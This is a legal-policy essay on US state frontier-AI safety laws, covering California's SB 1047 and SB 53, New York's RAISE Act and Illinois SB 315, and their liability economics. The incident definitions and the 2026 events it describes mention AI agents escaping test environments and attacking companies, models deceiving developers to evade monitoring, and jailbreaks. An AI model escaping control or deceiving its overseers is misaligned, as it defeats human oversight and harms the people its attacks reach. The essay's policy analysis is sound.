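From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. An event counted as a safety incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of its controls.

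The whistleblower section protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers as well as employees. They could report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who had used it.

### What the attorney general could do

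Suppose a developer spends more than $100 million on computing power to train a model. The developer promises in its safety protocol to test the model for hacking ability, but it skips the tests and releases the model. A criminal then uses the model to wreck a hospital's computers.

The attorney general would first have to prove a violation, which would be easy here because the developer ignored its own protocol. To get the main civil penalty, the attorney general would then have to show that the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This clause did not require a critical harm, so damage to one hospital could be enough.

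The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one.

| Cost of training compute | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The bill had no rule for counting violations. If a court treated the skipped tests, the missing safeguards and the release itself as three violations, the maximum penalty for the $100 million model might be $70 million. The formula left out salaries, data costs and the size of the harm. If a cyberattack did $500 million in damage, a first penalty of $10 million would be 2 percent of the loss.

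SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek compensation and punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Penalties would have gone into a state enforcement fund, but the final text didn't specify who would receive the damages. The June version had specified "persons aggrieved", according to the Assembly committee's summary. The bill gave injured people no right to sue under it themselves. It would have voided contract terms that shifted liability onto users and required courts to look past corporate structures that a developer had built to avoid paying.

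The attorney general could also seek an injunction, and the bill's text did not make harm a condition for seeking one. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so one would have been hard to get. Still, an attorney general who learned that a company was about to release a model without testing whether it could help build a biological weapon could have gone to court immediately.

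Under SB 1047, a developer that never wrote a safety protocol would have owed no compute-based penalty if it had not harmed or endangered anyone. SB 53, the bill's successor, is stricter on this one point.

### What the August amendments changed

The final text came out of a negotiation. Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, partly to meet objections from the AI company Anthropic, and the two versions differ most in these respects:

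| | June 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Main civil penalty | No stated condition of harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Damages | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No stated condition |
| Court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model | Listed as remedies | No longer mentioned by name |
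| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard from confidence in the result to the developer's conduct. A developer that runs every test experts recommend and gets inconclusive results has arguably been careful, but it can't offer much assurance. Calvin explains the change by saying that models behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes "reasonable care" as a well-established common-law standard.

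The concession was probably smaller than it sounds, because the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban didn't mention care. A developer with inconclusive tests would still have had to decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and a court could have disagreed.

The change in enforcement mattered more, though press reports exaggerated it. The attorney general could no longer seek the main penalty, a fine, for negligence that had neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent threat. This is a real loss for catastrophic risk, because negligence is usually all that a regulator can see in advance. But the attorney general could still seek injunctions before a catastrophe, and fines if the negligence had caused harm or an imminent threat. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstates the change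 when it says the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened.

### A tort standard with a public enforcer

SB 1047 left "reasonable care" for a court to define, as tort law does. It listed four factors for the court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how that protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

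The comparison with other companies resembles the way American courts use custom in negligence cases, as evidence of what is reasonable that isn't conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the classic example, a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. Similarly, a frontier developer couldn't have excused itself by showing that all its competitors skipped the same test.

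Unlike the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit, the attorney general could seek an injunction based on the breach alone. This combination makes the bill a hybrid, and the senators who debated a federal duty of care in 2026 were considering a similar approach.

Developers already owe a duty of care under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the law should hold them to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. On that view, SB 1047's central duty mostly restated one that developers already had.

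The common law is less settled when a user harms a stranger. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says only that developers "may" owe a duty to third parties. If a user jailbreaks a model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, the paper would excuse the developer only if the attempt was sophisticated, because a broader excuse could let developers profit from weak safeguards. SB 1047 addressed much of this problem explicitly, because its duty covered harms that a model materially enabled.

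That clarity would have applied to the attorney general's suits. A victim suing under the common law would still have had to argue about duty and causation. The bill preserved all existing claims, though, and might have helped victims indirectly, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The protocols, test records and audits would also have given plaintiffs evidence. The bill therefore added little to developers' duties in principle, but it made it much more likely that someone could enforce those duties, especially before a disaster.

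### The arguments over the bill

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's main argument, that society has a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and "then wringing our hands". AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reports that Elon Musk also supported it and that Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

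The Assembly committee made the more practical argument that the bill covered only companies that could spend $100 million on a single model, and that its risk assessments broadly matched what those companies already said they did. This is hard to rebut, because a developer that tests its models as carefully as it claims would have had some extra paperwork and an auditor to pay, and the bill was meant for developers that don't.

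San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at risk. One critic told ABC News that the state shouldn't hamstring its leading industry over "a theoretical scenario". That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, but it became a poor one in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies.

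*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the better objection that judges and juries would set the standard for preventing misuse by a developer's customers. But that is true of negligence law in general. The veto didn't stop juries from deciding such cases, and SB 1047 would at least have given courts documents and a list of factors to judge by.

The most serious difficulty concerned models with downloadable weights. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over many altered copies too, and the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that anyone could guarantee those copies were safe. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times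 as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. If so little data can undo a safeguard, a careful developer might conclude that it could never release the weights of a dangerous model. The bill's supporters presumably thought that conclusion was right, while open-source developers saw it as a ban.

The final wording made this even less clear. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap tampering that people worried about most. The developer would still have had to consider such tampering when testing the original model.

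### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He also said it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

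The first two reasons concern scope and the third concerns evidence. The veto message doesn't mention reasonable care, the attorney general's lawsuits or the size of the penalties. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". His phrase "stringent standards" comes closest to addressing the duty itself, but he was objecting to where those standards applied.

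The veto message's objection about small models has some force, but it supports a broader bill. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million one, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. The objection about basic functions is weaker. The ban on release depended on a risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, which drafting emails doesn't create, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance every setting in which people will use it. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's retort that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

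Newsom's later choices make it doubtful that scope was his only objection to SB 1047. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 still selects models and companies by size, but it omits the general duty of care, the mandatory audits and the shutdown requirement. The industry's opposition to those provisions is a more likely explanation for the veto than anything in the veto message, although nothing Newsom wrote proves it.

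In September 2026, after the agent attacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to require a "kill switch", outside evaluators and broader incident reports. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that some of these measures came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which go further than SB 1047 in places. The state could itself order a shutdown in an emergency, and it would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which answers his earlier objection about small models. The attacks also supplied some of the evidence he had found missing in 2024. But the governor's list of proposals still includes no general duty of reasonable care for a court to apply.

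## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and what does a violation cost?

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report on their models and on certain accidents. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care. New York's RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047 and banned deploying dangerous models, but the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 copies most of its wording from SB 53.

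### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its lighter duties on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The 10^26-operation threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training through rewards), so a model can cross it after its first training run. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, advises companies that retrain or substantially modify frontier models to check whether they have duties too.

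The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would stay in the lower tier, however powerful its model. SB 1047 would have closed this gap because it had no revenue test.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose serious catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

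### Which catastrophes count

However large the possible losses, SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if they would come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
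- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a gap for attacks that humans oversee. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not count unless the model also escaped someone's control. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

The damage must come from a single incident. Fifty separate ransomware attacks costing $30 million each would do $1.5 billion in damage, which is above the act's $1 billion threshold, but they wouldn't meet the definition unless a court treated them as one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

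### What goes into a safety framework

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- reducing the risks that those assessments find;
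- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out these processes;
- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

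For the second subject, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model could help a biology student make a known pathogen. It might then promise stronger filters and tighter security for any model past that point.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets a company weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker rules, and tell the public a few weeks later. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification.

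Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. No clause in the act lets the attorney general demand the full text, though a court could presumably order a developer to produce it in a lawsuit.

### No limit on the risk itself

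SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The strongest part of the law is the duty to comply, which makes a company's published promises legally binding. Before 2026, a developer that dropped a promised safety test risked mainly embarrassment, but now it can be fined.

SB 53 lets large frontier developers decide what to promise. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", and the developer also chooses the safeguards that go with them. The law does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe, require a particular test or ban the release of a model because it is too dangerous. The closest it comes to a general standard is a statement in its findings, which creates no duty, that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care".

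Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models that failed the same test for giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Company A has broken the law because its framework promised not to release any such model. Company B's framework promised only that senior managers would weigh such risks against the model's benefits, so it has complied if they did so.

The act sets some minimum for what counts as a framework. It defines one as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the penalty clause refers to a "compliant document". The attorney general could therefore argue that a page of platitudes isn't a framework. Company B's document is harder to challenge because it describes a process that could lead to a decision not to release. The company still decides how much mitigation is enough.

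### Reports on models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers can put this information in a system card or model card, as many already do.

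A company can publish its transparency report on the same day it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. Because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, a model used only by the company's own staff needs no report.

SB 53 partly fills that gap by separately requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose the assessments publicly, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the late amendments. The clause doesn't set how often a developer must make an assessment or how thorough it must be, so both again depend on the framework.

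A large part of the catastrophic risk comes from companies' internal use of their models. A company may use its most capable model to write software and run experiments for months before releasing it to customers. California's emergency officials should at least learn that the company has checked for dangers during that time, even if the public doesn't.

### Which accidents a developer must report

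A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines apply to all frontier developers, including those with little revenue.

Far fewer events qualify than the name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

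- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception item excludes behavior during a test designed to provoke it. It is also the only one that doesn't require harm.

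If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. Nor would it have to report an agent that escaped and did $50 million of damage to another company's servers, if nobody was injured and the agent hadn't deceived the developer. The California Legislature's analysis attributes part of this narrowness to a late amendment that limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually caused harm. This limit seems wrong for a law about catastrophes, because a warning would be most useful when the weights are stolen.

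Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. Members of the public can also submit reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports. It can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would matter if Congress passed a bill like the FRONTIER Act.

### False statements and whistleblowers

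Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a company that honestly underestimated its model's risk after competent testing, but not one that reported a test it never ran.

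SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

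A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can award legal fees. If there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, the court must also grant appropriate temporary protection, such as an order blocking a dismissal, which stays in force during an appeal.

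These rights are much stronger than those the act gives anyone else, but few people have them. SB 1047 protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments to SB 53 removed its protection for contractors. An engineer in another department who found a hidden test result by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Which breaches lead to a fine

SB 53's penalty clause covers four breaches, and only large frontier developers can owe the fine:

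1. failing to publish or send a required document, or publishing or sending one that doesn't comply;
2. making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
3. failing to report a critical safety incident as required;
4. failing to follow the company's own framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. An earlier version allowed $10 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

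The lower tier of developers therefore has duties with no fine attached:

| Duty | Developer with $500 million or less in revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No duty | Fine for a breach |
| Basic transparency report | Duty, but no fine | Fine for a breach |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk | No duty | Fine for a breach |
| Report critical safety incidents | Duty, but no fine | Fine for a breach |
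| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Duty, but no fine | Fine for a breach |
| No retaliation against covered employees | Employee can sue | Employee can sue |

The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a large developer skips a test its framework requires, states in its transparency report that it ran the test, and then hides a critical safety incident, it has committed at least three violations, so the maximum penalty is at least $3 million. The attorney general might argue that each day of silence about the incident was a new violation, but nothing in the text clearly supports that. The maximum is also the same whether the incident injured one person or killed a thousand. These penalties are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though they might still change a company's behavior.

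### Can a court order a developer to stop?

SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The attorney general can't use it to ask a court to halt a release or order a developer to run a missing test. The only injunctions the law mentions are for whistleblowers.

However, SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, which arguably include a company ignoring its own framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta used this law against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law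 and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

An injunction based on a breach of SB 53 could only enforce SB 53. A judge could order Company A to keep its promise about biological weapons. Company B made no such promise, so the attorney general would need another legal ground to stop its release.

### New York's bill of June 2025

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill on June 12, 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The version they passed would have stopped Company B, because it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, 2025, *Responsible AI safety and education act*). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused or materially enabled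 through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's conduct that would be a serious crime and involved no meaningful human intervention.

"Deploy" included internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban also applied to a dangerous model that only a company's own staff used.

The bill applied to a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it gains similar abilities.

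If a criminal used the model, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the crime was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions are familiar from tort law, but only the attorney general could sue under the bill.

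The bill's other duties resembled SB 1047's. They included a written safety protocol, safeguards, test records and incident reports within 72 hours. State officials could see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers might have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require.

New York's maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The attorney general could also seek an injunction. Unlike the main penalty in the final version of SB 1047, New York's fines did not require harm or an imminent threat, so a developer could have owed $10 million for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the model hurt nobody.

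Many summaries of the RAISE Act mix up its versions. Cooley's otherwise careful comparison lists an annual outside audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed. Both were in the bill's first print, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, but neither was in the text the legislature passed in June. The first print also set fines at 5 percent of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion on that computing would have been fined $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

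### How California's text replaced it

City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. The legislature agreed to use it as the base and strengthen it with a few changes. In the approval message that Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul complained that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

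That complaint is fair about "unreasonable risk", which the bill left undefined. But instead of removing the ban, the legislature could have defined the phrase, listed factors for a court to weigh as SB 1047 did, or let a regulator fill in the details.

Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. That text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27. New York's ban on deploying dangerous models therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

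### What New York will require from January 2027

The final text of New York's law is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals and replaces the earlier article. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer. A developer's framework must cover the same ten subjects as in California, but New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. As in California, the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and no clause limits how much risk it can accept.

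New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The developer therefore can't delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

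New York also assigns oversight to a new dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it at least every two years, name their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The act doesn't give the office power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous, although the filing requirement looks a little like licensing. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file.

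New York's office can make rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more reports or publications, for example about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks comparable authority, and its main rulemaking power is to recognize equivalent federal rules. New York could therefore require much more detailed disclosure without passing a new law.

The office probably couldn't restore the deployment ban by rule. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The RAISE Act contains no shutdown duty, so a developer could argue that a rule requiring a kill switch exceeded the office's powers. New legislation would be a safer basis.

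Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for the same four kinds of breach as in California. The act expressly creates no private right of action and has no clause on injunctions. However, the attorney general has a general power to seek court orders against repeated or persistent illegality in business, which might apply to a company that kept ignoring its framework.

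| | SB 53 | RAISE bill, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Test for a large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on deploying a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
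| Registration | No | No | At least every two years, with a fee |
| Power to add reporting rules | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Maximum for three violations | $3 million | $70 million | $7 million |
| Injunction clause | Only for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Injured people can sue under it | No | No | No |

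A developer that works in both states could be fined under both laws for the same conduct, such as breaking a framework it had published to satisfy both. Neither statute reduces liability under other laws, which matters more to injured people than to the attorneys general.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. The new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, has opened registration, and large developers must register by January 1.

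### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is also the first to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't begin until January 1, 2028. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, and its basic reporting deadline is 72 hours, as in New York.

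The auditor must have access to staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

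The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which came before the enacted text, sets the same penalties as New York's and makes a missed audit one of the breaches that can lead to a fine. Only the attorney general can collect the fine, and the bill gives injured people no right to sue.

Under the other two laws, the state may not find out that a company has ignored its framework unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. Illinois's audits address this weakness. The auditor has to check whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether that framework is any good, so Company B could pass every year.

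## Would the prospect of lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company more careful only if it expects victims to sue, win and collect. All three are likely enough when the product is a faulty toaster, but after a catastrophe victims might not sue, might not win or might not collect. The economist Steven Shavell had worked out most of the reasons by the early 1980s.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, compares two ways of controlling accidents: making people pay for the harm they cause and setting safety rules in advance. Shavell argues that which works better depends on whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

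### Shavell's test applied to frontier AI

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers have the models, the test results and most of the experts, so this factor favors liability.

Developers have to look for dangers before they can know about them, and lawsuits give them a reason not to look. In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that a test revealing a danger also gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. A company can use the same test to show that it was careful, so lawsuits also give it a reason to test. Ramakrishnan still finds the problem especially troubling for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what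 their own models can do.

Frontier AI developers are poorly placed to pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause. The chance that they would be sued depends on how the disaster happens. If an agent running on a developer's own servers wrecks a hospital network, there may be logs showing what it did, and the hospital will have lawyers to bring a case. If a criminal does the same with a model downloaded a year earlier, the victims may never learn which model it was.

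Running costs are the least important factor in choosing between liability and regulation for frontier AI. Liability adds court costs only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator needs staff every year, and this difference would normally favor liability for rare accidents. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and inspecting all of them would cost very little compared with a trillion-dollar loss.

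Shavell concluded that liability is well suited to the typical tort, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. Frontier AI, with its small chance of enormous harm to strangers, looks much more like the second group. But Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Similarly, in a mathematical model of AI products by Chen and co-authors, a good liability rule can produce the right amount of research into general risks but not into extreme ones, where regulation can do better.

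### A developer that can't pay

The judgment-proof problem varies with a company's wealth. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion for the world but only $50 million for the developer, which can't lose more than its assets, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely.

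The developer's expected liability is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm or by its assets, whichever is smaller. A richer company would choose differently:

| Developer's assets | Expected liability | Would it buy the $200 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | Indifferent |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |

The table assumes that victims always sue and win. If they won only half the time, the developer would need $400 billion in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

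Liability gives a developer even less reason to adopt a safeguard that only limits the damage. If a better shutdown system would cut the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the $50 billion developer would go bankrupt either way. Its expected liability would stay at $50 million, so liability would give it no reason to spend anything on the system.

Some frontier developers are much richer than this. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The private startups were in a weaker position because much of their value lay in algorithms, reputation and staff, and creditors can't recover the value of staff who leave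 for a competitor. A startup's high valuation would also probably collapse on the day of the catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

Strict liability doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A bankrupt company has lost everything whether it did $1 trillion or $5 trillion in damage, so under strict liability the difference doesn't matter to it. Under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing. Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose among three safety programs. Adding up the costs shows how far the argument goes:

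| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to the world | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

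Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, if the developer can count on a court to excuse any company with the advanced program, it pays $50 million for that program and owes no damages, which is less than the $60 million alternative. Negligence therefore works better here. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program, but on these numbers the incentive is too small. Even if only the comprehensive program satisfied the court, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

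After an accident, a developer that owes more than it has may also race ahead with something risky, since success could save the company and another disaster would cost it little. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection."

### Evidence from other hazardous industries

Companies do seem to arrange their affairs so that they can't pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries whose workers faced dangers such as diseases that appear decades after exposure. A large firm could move its most dangerous work into a small separate company with few assets for sick workers to claim. Using regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts were expanding liability, they attributed a rise of roughly 20 percent in the number of small corporations to efforts to avoid liability.

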